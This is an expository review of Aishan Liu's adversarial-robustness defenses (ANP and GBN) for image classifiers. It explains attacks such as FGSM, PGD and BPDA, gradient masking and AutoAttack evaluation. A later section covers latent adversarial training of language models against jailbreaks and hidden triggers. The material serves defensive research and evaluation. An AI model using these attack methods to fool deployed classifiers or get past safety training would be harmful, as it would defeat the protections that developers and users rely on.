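# Aishan Liu's research on robust training and defenses for deep networks

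## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how a defense is tested

Aishan Liu is an associate professor of computer science at Beihang University in Beijing. Liu studies the safety and security of AI systems, in particular how attackers can fool neural networks and how developers can make that harder. Liu received a PhD from Beihang in 2021 under Wei Li and Xianglong Liu. During the doctorate, Liu interned at Tencent's AI Lab and visited the University of Sydney, under Dacheng Tao, and the University of California, Berkeley, under Dawn Song. The *Selected Publications* list on Liu's website contains several dozen papers since 2019 and a Chinese textbook on AI security from 2025.

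Liu's two main defenses both change how a network trains. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANP, which adds noise to the network's inner layers. *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) introduced GBN, a layer that keeps separate statistics for each kind of attack. Judging either defense requires knowing the attacks it is meant to stop, the standard way of training against them, and how a test can make a weak defense look strong.

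### What an attacker may change

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values x and returns a label f(x). An adversarial example is an altered image x′, built on purpose so that

f(x′) ≠ y while ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct label, the double bars measure the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on that size. The limit is meant to keep the true label fixed. A change too small to notice should not turn an image of a cat into an image of a dog, so if the network's answer changes, the network is wrong.

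Researchers measure the change in several ways, and each gives a perturbation type. The ℓ1 size is the sum of all the pixel changes, the ℓ2 size is their Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one pixel. An image of two pixels is enough to show the difference. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the limit is 0.3:

| Change to the two pixels | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Limits that permit it |
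|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | all three |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.2 | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.3 | ℓ∞ only |

In two dimensions, the permitted changes fill a diamond for ℓ1, a disc for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞. If the three limits are equal, the square contains the other two shapes, but in practice the limits differ. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, the GBN experiments set them at 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 0.03 for ℓ∞. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 0.03 satisfies the ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ1 size of about 92 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.7, both far over their limits. Changing a single value by 0.5 satisfies the ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits but breaks the ℓ∞ limit. A defense against one type of change therefore does not necessarily help against another.

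### FGSM and PGD

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a weighted sum to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a unit multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the results. If each input shifts by ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 0.03, the sum grows by about 92m.

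The same paper turned this idea into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss L, a number that is high when the output is far from the correct label. The next step is to differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels, where training would differentiate with respect to the weights θ. The attacker keeps only the sign of each derivative and moves every pixel by ε in that direction:

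x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The FGSM perturbation is the most damaging ℓ∞ change possible for a linear classifier, but for a deep network it is only an estimate based on the slope at one point. The estimate is often good. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples at ε = 0.25.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single stride with many short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It starts from a random point within the limit, computes the gradient there, takes a step of size α that raises the loss, and moves the result back to the nearest permitted point if it has left the permitted region. Then it repeats:

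xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · g).

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define g for any norm as the unit-sized step that increases the loss fastest. For ℓ∞, g is the sign of the gradient, and the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. For ℓ2, g is the gradient scaled to length one, and for ℓ1, it changes only the pixel with the largest gradient in magnitude.

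To test whether PGD is close to the best an attacker can do, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well on their own networks but not on networks with more unusual loss surfaces, and these exceptions cause much of the difficulty in testing defenses.

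### Adversarial training and its price

Mądry and colleagues also stated the training problem in the form that later work adopted:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of permitted changes and E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which finds the weights that give the lowest average loss on the changed images. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels. This method is PGD adversarial training, abbreviated as PAT in the ANP paper.

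Danskin's theorem supports the update. If the attack finds the true maximum of a smooth loss, a gradient step computed at that point also improves the outer objective. Neither condition quite holds for a real network, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their runs.

The choice of inner attack strongly affects robustness. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε overfitted to the narrow set of changes FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD.

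Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a wide residual network reached 95.2% after ordinary training. After PGD adversarial training it reached 87.3%, and its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues explain that adversarial training needs a boundary that separates the whole box of permitted changes around each image, rather than just the images as points. That boundary is more convoluted, and a network without the capacity to represent it loses accuracy on ordinary images. Their smallest networks ended up predicting the same class for every image. Adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues lowered the clean error of one MNIST network from 0.94% to 0.84% with FGSM training, perhaps because digits are much easier to tell apart.

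### Worst case and average case

Fog, blur and sensor noise also damage images, but nobody chooses them to fool a particular network. Researchers call such damage corruption and measure robustness to it as an average. In the ANP paper, Liu and colleagues define this robustness as the probability of a correct answer, averaged over a set of corruption functions. Adversarial robustness instead concerns the worst change within the limit.

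Researchers can easily estimate a model's average error under random corruption by applying a few thousand corruptions and counting the errors. Finding the worst case requires a search, and a search that finds no failure is only weak evidence that none exists. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who looks for it may find it directly.

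Robustness to random noise does not automatically bring robustness to adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network with random noise of size ε on every pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% with no defense and 17.9% with FGSM adversarial training. Random changes mostly cancel out in a weighted sum, while FGSM's changes all push the sum in the same direction.

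### Batch normalization

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which keep the values inside the network on a steady scale. For each channel (one of the parallel feature maps in a layer), the layer computes

x̂ = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ξ) + β.

During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that channel over the current batch of images. The small constant ξ prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β along with its other weights. Suppose four images give a channel the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5 and the variance is 5, so the 8 becomes 3/√5, or about 1.34, before γ and β act on it.

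At test time there may be no batch to average over, and a prediction should not depend on which other images happen to arrive with it. The layer therefore uses stored running averages, which it has updated after each training batch:

stored mean ← (1 − ρ) · stored mean + ρ · batch mean,

with a matching rule for the variance and ρ as the update weight. The stored values suit test images that resemble the training mixture. If the stored mean and variance are both 5 and the incoming images center on 7, the channel's average comes out near 0.89 instead of 0, and later layers receive inputs unlike those they trained on. One set of averages has to serve clean and attacked images alike, which is the difficulty GBN's separate statistics address.

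### Testing a defense

A test begins with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, and either queries the network and observes its outputs or builds adversarial examples on a similar network and hopes they transfer. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the defense, following the cryptographic principle that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. They concede that ℓp limits match real attackers poorly, but argue for using them because a network that fails under such narrow limits will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

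Standard attacks are only a first test of a defense, because their designers tuned them on earlier networks. An adaptive attack, designed against the particular defense, is a harder test. By 2020 nearly all new defense papers included some form of adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen of the recent defenses they tested, which came from leading conferences. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without reworking it for the new one. They also found that many defenses, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone, which matters for any method that builds on adversarial training.

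Many of these failures come from gradient masking, in which the defense deprives the attacker of useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Some defenses, for instance, put a denoising filter with no usable derivative in front of the network. The attacker can run the filter normally in the forward direction and treat it as if it returned its input unchanged when computing gradients. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defenses that did not depend on masking.

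Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterated one such as PGD. The iterated attack is strictly stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with no size limit still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
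- A larger limit does not bring more successes.

Carlini and colleagues include the same comparisons in their checklist and advise making them image by image, since an average can hide cases where only the weaker attack succeeds. They also point out that an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image solid gray, so a reported accuracy above random guessing at that limit must be a mistake. The checklist can reveal masking but can't rule it out, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that authors had begun to treat a clean result as proof that no masking was present.

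### AutoAttack and later guidance

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings so that defenders don't have to tune them. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, each with a different loss function. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Union accuracy, the relevant measure for GBN, extends this rule to every attack of every perturbation type tried.

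AutoAttack was tested on 49 published models without random components, and for all but one it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and thirty for 8. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. The accuracy of k-winners-take-all, a defense that zeroes all but the largest values in each layer and so makes the gradients useless, dropped from 52.4% to 18.5%. This defense also showed the second warning sign, because the black-box Square Attack left 20.4% accuracy while the better of the two PGD versions left 32.3%.

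Overconfidence can mask gradients too. When a network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the computer rounds the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss to zero. On one such network, PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.7%, while PGD with the other loss lowered it to 41.2%.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses. A poor score is strong evidence against a defense, but a good score is weaker evidence for it because a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a new design. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still relies on the 2019 checklist and AutoAttack, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) repeats the warning that robust accuracy depends heavily on how the tester configures the attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, judge that even robustness to small ℓp changes remains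 largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lack rigor.

A newer concern is that measured robustness depends on the attack software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same computation budget, and scored each by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. The same network would therefore have seemed much more robust when tested with the second library. Liu's papers on ANP and GBN both used a third library, Foolbox, so the robust accuracies they report also depend on how well Foolbox's attacks work.

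## Adversarial Noise Propagation: training with noise in the hidden layers

PGD adversarial training changes only the image, but a small change in the pixels can grow as it passes through the layers and become large near the output. Liu and colleagues designed ANP to train the inner layers against such changes by adding noise to the values inside the network. They expected this to help with corruption as well as adversarial examples, because both disturb the hidden layers. The journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in 2021.

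### The objective and its gradient

A deep network turns an image z₀ into a series of hidden states z₁, z₂ and so on, one per layer. ANP adds a noise term to each state before the next layer acts on it:

zₘ₊₁ = f(zₘ + rₘ; θ).

The training problem becomes

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over r of ( L(y, F(x; θ, r)) − η‖r‖ₚ ) ].

Here r is the noise in all the layers, and F(x; θ, r) is the network's output with that noise. The inner maximum finds the noise that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum finds weights that keep the loss low despite it. PGD adversarial training puts a hard limit on the size of the noise, whereas this objective subtracts a penalty that grows with it. If all the noise is in z₀, the image itself, the problem is close to ordinary adversarial training, which Liu and colleagues therefore treat as a special case.

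To find the worst noise, the algorithm needs the gradient of the loss with respect to rₘ. The noise enters the network only through the sum zₘ + rₘ, so nudging rₘ has exactly the same effect as nudging zₘ by the same amount. The two gradients are equal. Back-propagation already computes the gradient for zₘ, since it works backward from the gradient at each layer to the gradient at the layer before:

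gₘ₋₁ = gₘ · ∂zₘ/∂zₘ₋₁.

One backward pass therefore supplies the gradients for the weights and for the noise in every layer.

### The algorithm

For each mini-batch (the group of images used in one training step), the noise starts at zero. The algorithm then repeats three steps k times:

1. Run back-propagation and update the weights.
2. Update the noise at each chosen layer: r ← (1 − η)r + (ε/k) · g/‖g‖.
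3. Run the same images forward again, adding the stored noise after each chosen layer's weighted sum and before its activation function.

In this formula, ε sets the size of the hidden noise, not of a change to the pixels. Suppose a layer has two values, its gradient is g = (3, 4), and ε = 0.3, k = 3 and η = 0.1. The gradient has length 5, so g/‖g‖ is (0.6, 0.8), and ε/k is 0.1. The first update gives r = (0.06, 0.08). If the gradient keeps its direction, the second update gives 0.9 × (0.06, 0.08) + (0.06, 0.08) = (0.114, 0.152), and the third gives about (0.163, 0.217). The noise then has length 0.271, compared with 0.3 after three updates without the shrinking factor (1 − η).

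The shrinking factor doesn't quite match the objective. It would come from a gradient step on a squared penalty, (η/2)‖r‖². The objective's unsquared penalty would shrink the noise by a fixed amount at each step, so the algorithm is best read as a practical approximation.

After training, the network runs without the noise, so ANP adds nothing to the cost of a prediction.

### The cost of training

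ANP puts each mini-batch through k passes, where ordinary training needs one. With k = 3, the value Liu and colleagues used in their layer experiments, training for the same number of epochs (full rounds through the data) takes about three times as much computation. Their statement that ANP "introduces no additional computations" is true only of a single pass, because the noise gradients come with the weight gradients.

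The claim would be true if ANP reduced the number of epochs to keep the total work constant, as a similar method does. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) also took the attack gradient from the backward pass that updates the weights, though they perturbed only the image. They repeated each mini-batch m times and divided the number of epochs by m. On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, training took 785 minutes, against 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 46.8%, slightly above the 45.8% of the PGD-trained network. ANP's published algorithm does not reduce the number of epochs in this way.

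ANP still takes less computation than PGD adversarial training, which needs about K + 1 passes for a K-step attack. With seven steps, that is about eight passes, compared with ANP's three. ANP's extra passes also contribute to training, since it updates the weights on each of them.

### Which layers matter

To test whether every layer needs noise, Liu and colleagues next trained versions of VGG-16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 with noise in different layers. They measured robustness to white-box FGSM and to a set of corruptions. Both measures improved as they added noise to the first few layers and were best with noise in the first four. Adding noise to deeper layers as well made the network less robust. When they perturbed one layer at a time, robustness was lower for deeper layers. ANP did about as well as plain FGSM adversarial training with one pass (k =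 1) and much better with three (k = 3).

In another test, they took an ANP-trained network and replaced one layer's stored batch normalization statistics with those of an ordinary network. Replacing the statistics of a shallow layer did the most damage. This is weaker evidence, because a mismatch in an early layer disturbs every later layer, regardless of where the robustness comes from.

The experiments with pairs of layers fit the conclusion less well. The first layer worked best when paired with the fourth, and the seventh worked best when paired with the thirteenth, the deepest. Liu and colleagues attribute both results to the importance of shallow layers, but that can't explain the second. All of these comparisons also used just one network and a one-step attack.

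*Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) provides some support. It let a 20-layer network learn how much random noise to add to each layer's weights during adversarial training. The learned noise levels were between 0.049 and 0.771 in the first five layers and at most 0.033 in the other fifteen.

### What the theorem can show

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Their Theorem 1 concerns a simple network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. According to the theorem, noise ε₁ to ε_L in the layers changes the output by at most

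‖W_L ⋯ W₁ε₁‖ + … + ‖W_Lε_L‖.

Noise passes through every matrix if it is added in the first layer, but through only one if it is added in the last. Liu and coauthors conclude from this that shallow layers affect clean accuracy more than deep layers do and are more critical to robustness.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because which layer dominates depends on whether the layers amplify or shrink their input. If each of three layers doubles its input, the three terms carry factors of 8, 4 and 2, and the first layer dominates. The factors become 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 if each layer halves its input, so the last layer dominates. An upper bound also doesn't give the actual size of the change.

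The inequality is also incorrect as printed. Suppose W₁ leaves two inputs unchanged and W₂ subtracts the second from the first. Noise of (1, 1) cancels, so the bound is zero. But for the input (1, −5), ReLU gives (1, 0) and the output is 1. With the noise, the input is (2, −4), ReLU gives (2, 0) and the output is 2. Using the product of the matrices' norms would repair the proof, but it gives a looser bound with the same limitations.

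Even a correct bound would only compare the same weights with and without noise. Robustness depends on how training with noise changes the weights, and the theorem doesn't cover training, so the case for shallow layers rests on the experiments. Liu and colleagues concede that the reasons for the pattern "remain unclear".

### Clean and corrupted images

The table gives the main CIFAR-10 results for VGG-16. The accuracy columns are percentages, and lower is better in the last two columns.

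| Training | Clean | PGD | BPDA | C&W | Corruption error (mCE) | Flip rate (mFR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| FGSM | 86.1 | 8.1 | 24.5 | 31.6 | 85.7 | 131.2 |
| FGSM from several models | 87.5 | 9.9 | 37.6 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 108.3 |
| "Free", m = 4 | 88.9 | 38.2 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 92.5 | 115.6 |
| PGD | 83.1 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 42.4 | 98.1 | 121.8 |
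| ANP | 91.7 | 28.9 | 43.5 | 48.1 | 75.7 | 79.2 |

ANP costs almost no clean accuracy: 91.7%, against 92.1% after ordinary training and 83.1% after PGD adversarial training.

ANP also has the best corruption results. To compute mCE, the tester adds up a network's errors on each type of corruption at five levels of severity, divides by the ordinary network's errors, and averages over 15 types. ANP scored 75.7, roughly a quarter fewer errors than the ordinary network, and the next best method scored 81.8. ANP was the only defense that lowered the flip rate, which measures how often the predicted label changes from one frame to the next in sequences of slightly changing images, again relative to the ordinary network.

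These are the strongest results in the paper because corruptions such as fog are made without using gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the scores. However, the comparison includes only one training method designed for corruption, training with Gaussian noise, which scored 117.2, worse than no defense.

### Results under attack

Liu and colleagues say ANP has a significant advantage under white-box attack and concede only that it is slightly weaker than PGD adversarial training on ImageNet, where it scored 27.4% against 28.7%. The gap is far bigger in their CIFAR-10 results. Under PGD attack, ANP kept 28.9% accuracy on VGG-16 against 41.4% for PGD adversarial training, and 29.9% against 41.9% on ResNet-18.

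The claimed advantage comes from the other two attacks. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to attack through a filter with no usable derivative. An ANP network has no such filter, so the BPDA attack that Liu and colleagues ran is just FGSM repeated for only five iterations. On ResNet-18, ANP scored 54.0% under this attack, 24 points more than under PGD. The PGD-trained network's two scores differed by only about three points.

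C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for a small ℓ2 change that flips the label. It reduced the undefended VGG-16 to 8.2% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to zero, so C&W was also a weaker attack in this setup. Any one attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so defenses are best compared by their lowest scores. By that measure, PGD adversarial training beats ANP by about 12 points on both networks. "Free" training also beats ANP, by more than nine points on VGG-16, although it uses the same gradient shortcut as ANP and perturbs only the image.

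In the black-box tests, Liu and colleagues made adversarial examples on other networks and transferred them. ANP usually had the highest accuracy, often by a percentage point or less. But the PGD-trained VGG-16 scored 85.5% on the transferred PGD examples and only 83.1% on clean images, so this attack was weak and small differences in accuracy under it mean little.

ANP also does better than PGD adversarial training on the paper's own measure of distance to the decision boundary, at 47.4 against 42.2. Liu and colleagues computed this distance by moving each image in 1,000 random directions until the label changed. This tests robustness to noise more than robustness to a deliberate attack, so the result fits with ANP's good corruption scores and poor PGD scores.

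There seems to be no published independent test of ANP, with AutoAttack or anything else. A stronger test could lower all the figures. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), for example, reports a network with 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

### ANP combined with adversarial training

Because ANP acts on hidden layers, developers can use it alongside methods that alter the image. Liu and colleagues combined it with PGD adversarial training and with TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for predictions that change under attack. On VGG-16, the results were:

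| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.1% | 45.3% | 41.4% |
| ANP + PGD | 82.0% | 46.9% | 44.3% |
| TRADES | 83.2% | 47.9% | 47.6% |
| ANP + TRADES | 82.1% | 48.5% | 49.8% |

The gain of almost three points over PGD adversarial training is the best evidence that hidden noise helps against strong attacks. The 2.2-point gain over TRADES is less convincing, because the combined network did better under PGD than under FGSM, a warning sign of gradient masking. If we compare each network's lower score, the gain over TRADES is 0.9 points.

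The combinations also lose ANP's main advantage, high clean accuracy, which drops from 91.7% to about 82%. In these experiments, ANP achieves either high clean accuracy or good robustness to PGD, but not both.

### Earlier work on hidden noise

Before ANP, Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2017) put adversarial noise in hidden layers in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*. They saved the gradients from one mini-batch and used their signs to perturb the next. This needs only one pass per mini-batch, so it adds almost no computation. They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and a 56-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.5% to 94.1%. The gain was larger when they also perturbed deeper layers.

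Their robustness results resemble ANP's. Under FGSM at a strength of 0.1, training with noise in the hidden layers gave 68.4% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for FGSM training on the images alone, though hidden-layer noise gave higher accuracy on clean images.

Liu and colleagues argue that gradients from the same mini-batch should work better than saved ones. In their transfer tests with FGSM on ResNet-18, ANP scored 83.6% and the older method 45.8%. They left the older method out of their white-box table, however. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had tried same-batch gradients with a single step, and reached 69.9% instead of 68.4%. If ANP's advantage is real, much of it probably comes from the repeated passes.

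Other researchers used random noise. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) added noise layers that stay active at test time, which makes the gradient random and harder for an attacker to use. Rakin and colleagues made the noise level trainable and found that without adversarial training it shrank almost to zero, leaving 0% accuracy under PGD. With adversarial training, accuracy under PGD was 45.9%. *Learn2Perturb* (2020) reports that the learned noise still tends to fade during training, and proposes a different way to learn it. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that high robustness required noise in all the layers, contrary to the finding for ANP. That paper used random noise that was present at test time, so both results may be right.

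### Latent adversarial training of language models

The same idea has since become common in work on language models, where it is called latent adversarial training. Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't shift it slightly along a gradient as with pixels, but the hidden states are continuous. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained networks against the worst perturbation, up to a fixed size, of a single hidden layer. They credit the layer-wise method of 2017 and don't cite ANP.

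They wanted to protect against failures that developers haven't thought of, and they see it as an advantage that a perturbed hidden state need not correspond to any real input. This may also help explain ANP's results. Training on states that no slightly altered image could produce might help with varied corruption but still miss the particular states that PGD reaches.

Casper and colleagues chose fairly early layers in language models, such as the fourth of 32, but in their image network the best choice was after the last convolutional block. They were testing against unfamiliar attacks and hidden triggers, so this doesn't refute the finding that shallow layers matter most in VGG-16, but it suggests that the finding is not a general rule. Like Liu and colleagues, they had to choose the layer and the noise size by trial.

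Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed four evenly spaced layers at once and chose the noise to elicit a specific harmful response. They don't cite ANP either. On Llama 3 8B, attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer succeeded 6.8% of the time after this training and 13.5% after refusal training alone. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. The team still found jailbreaks by hand.

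The method is still used. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) takes 16 gradient steps to find the noise before it updates the weights, whereas ANP updates them after every step. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries to reduce the computation required. The approach in these papers closely resembles ANP but derives from the 2017 method.

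### Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks today

On CIFAR-10, the best results against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 are now far above any in the ANP experiments. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% under AutoAttack. They trained a large network on 300 million synthetic images and perturbed only the images. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used a different type of network and synthetic data to reach 75.0%, with a clean accuracy of 95.8%. That clean accuracy is higher than ANP's, so more data and larger networks have greatly reduced the loss in accuracy that ANP was meant to avoid.

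*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set one of the records by modifying the hidden layers of networks that had already gone through adversarial training. It replaces hidden values close to their channel's average with that average, which raised the best network's AutoAttack score from 73.7% to 75.3%. This replacement has a zero gradient near the average, so an adaptive attack is a more informative test of it than AutoAttack alone.

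Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% no matter how large the networks and datasets become. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer matched their original labels.

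## Gated Batch Normalization: separate statistics for each perturbation type

A network that resists one perturbation type can have little resistance to another. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, tested a CIFAR-10 network after PGD adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations. Its accuracy was 48.1% under ℓ∞ attack but only 7.7% under ℓ1. Because an attacker can choose the perturbation type, the relevant measure is union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack type tested, which was also 7.7%.

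Liu, Tang and colleagues designed GBN to raise union accuracy. They posted the paper in December 2020, and the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published the journal version, *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-Norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, in 2024.

### Training against several types at once

The obvious remedy is to train on every perturbation type. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this, both of which attack every training image separately with each type. AVG adds up the three losses, and MAX uses only the highest. If the losses are 0.5, 0.8 and 2.0, part of the AVG update goes toward attacks that the network already handles fairly well, while the MAX update is based only on the third.

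Multi steepest descent (MSD), which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2020, builds a single perturbation instead. At each step it computes the gradient once, uses it to try an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ step, and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

Croce and Hein applied all three methods to their ℓ∞-trained network for three further epochs. Accuracy is in percent:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
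|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 151 |
| AVG | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| MAX | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 306 |

Union accuracy rose above 40%, but accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell by three to five points. Training also took two to three times as long per epoch. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which covers 21 attacks, describes the same conflict between some perturbation types, where more robustness to one means less to the other.

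### The multi-domain hypothesis

Liu, Tang and colleagues suggest that mixed training suffers because each perturbation type forms its own domain, a set of inputs with its own statistical distribution. Mixed training stores one mean and variance per channel for clean images and three kinds of attacked images, and those values may fit none of these groups well.

A linear classifier shows how the types can differ. Suppose its score is w · x with w = (3, 4), and each attack has a limit of ε = 1. The most damaging changes, up to sign, are:

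- ℓ1: (0, 1). The attacker spends the whole budget on the input with the larger weight, and the score moves by 4.
- ℓ2: (0.6, 0.8). The change points along w, and the score moves by 5.
- ℓ∞: (1, 1). Both inputs move by the full amount, and the score moves by 7.

Each perturbation type moves all images of a class by the same vector, producing its own shifted copy of the data. With two equally common classes, each attack pushes the classes in opposite directions, so the shifts cancel in the overall mean that a normalization layer computes. The variance still changes. If the class centers are (3, 4) and (−3, −4), the spread between classes contributes (9, 16) to the variance of the two inputs. The ℓ1 attack reduces this to (9, 9), the ℓ2 attack to (5.76, 10.24) and the ℓ∞ attack to (4, 9), so a single stored variance can't match the clean data and all three attacks.

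It is less clear whether deep networks behave this way. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) found different statistics for clean and adversarial images inside a 26-layer network. Zhang (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, judged the gap between clean and adversarial statistics to be "not very large" and found that separating them helped less than separating γ and β, the scale and offset that a normalization layer learns. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), networks with shared statistics but separate γ and β did about as well as networks that separated both.

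These experiments compared clean images with adversarial ones, not three perturbation types with each other, so they don't refute the hypothesis. But they mean that a network with several branches could work well for some other reason, so GBN's accuracy alone isn't enough to confirm the hypothesis.

### How GBN works

A GBN layer takes the place of a batch normalization layer. It has four branches, one each for clean images and for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. Each branch has its own mean μₖ and variance σₖ². A small network called the gate looks at the layer's input and produces four weights gₖ that add up to 1. The layer normalizes its input in all four ways and takes the weighted sum:

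x̂ = Σₖ gₖ(x) · (x − μₖ) / √(σₖ² + ξ).

Suppose a channel has the value 8, and the four branches turn it into 1.5 (clean), 1.0 (ℓ1), 1.0 (ℓ2) and 0.5 (ℓ∞). If the gate's weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the output is 0.75. If an attacker gets the gate to treat the same input as mostly clean, with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the output is 1.3. This changes what later layers receive, so the defense depends on the gate as well as the branches.

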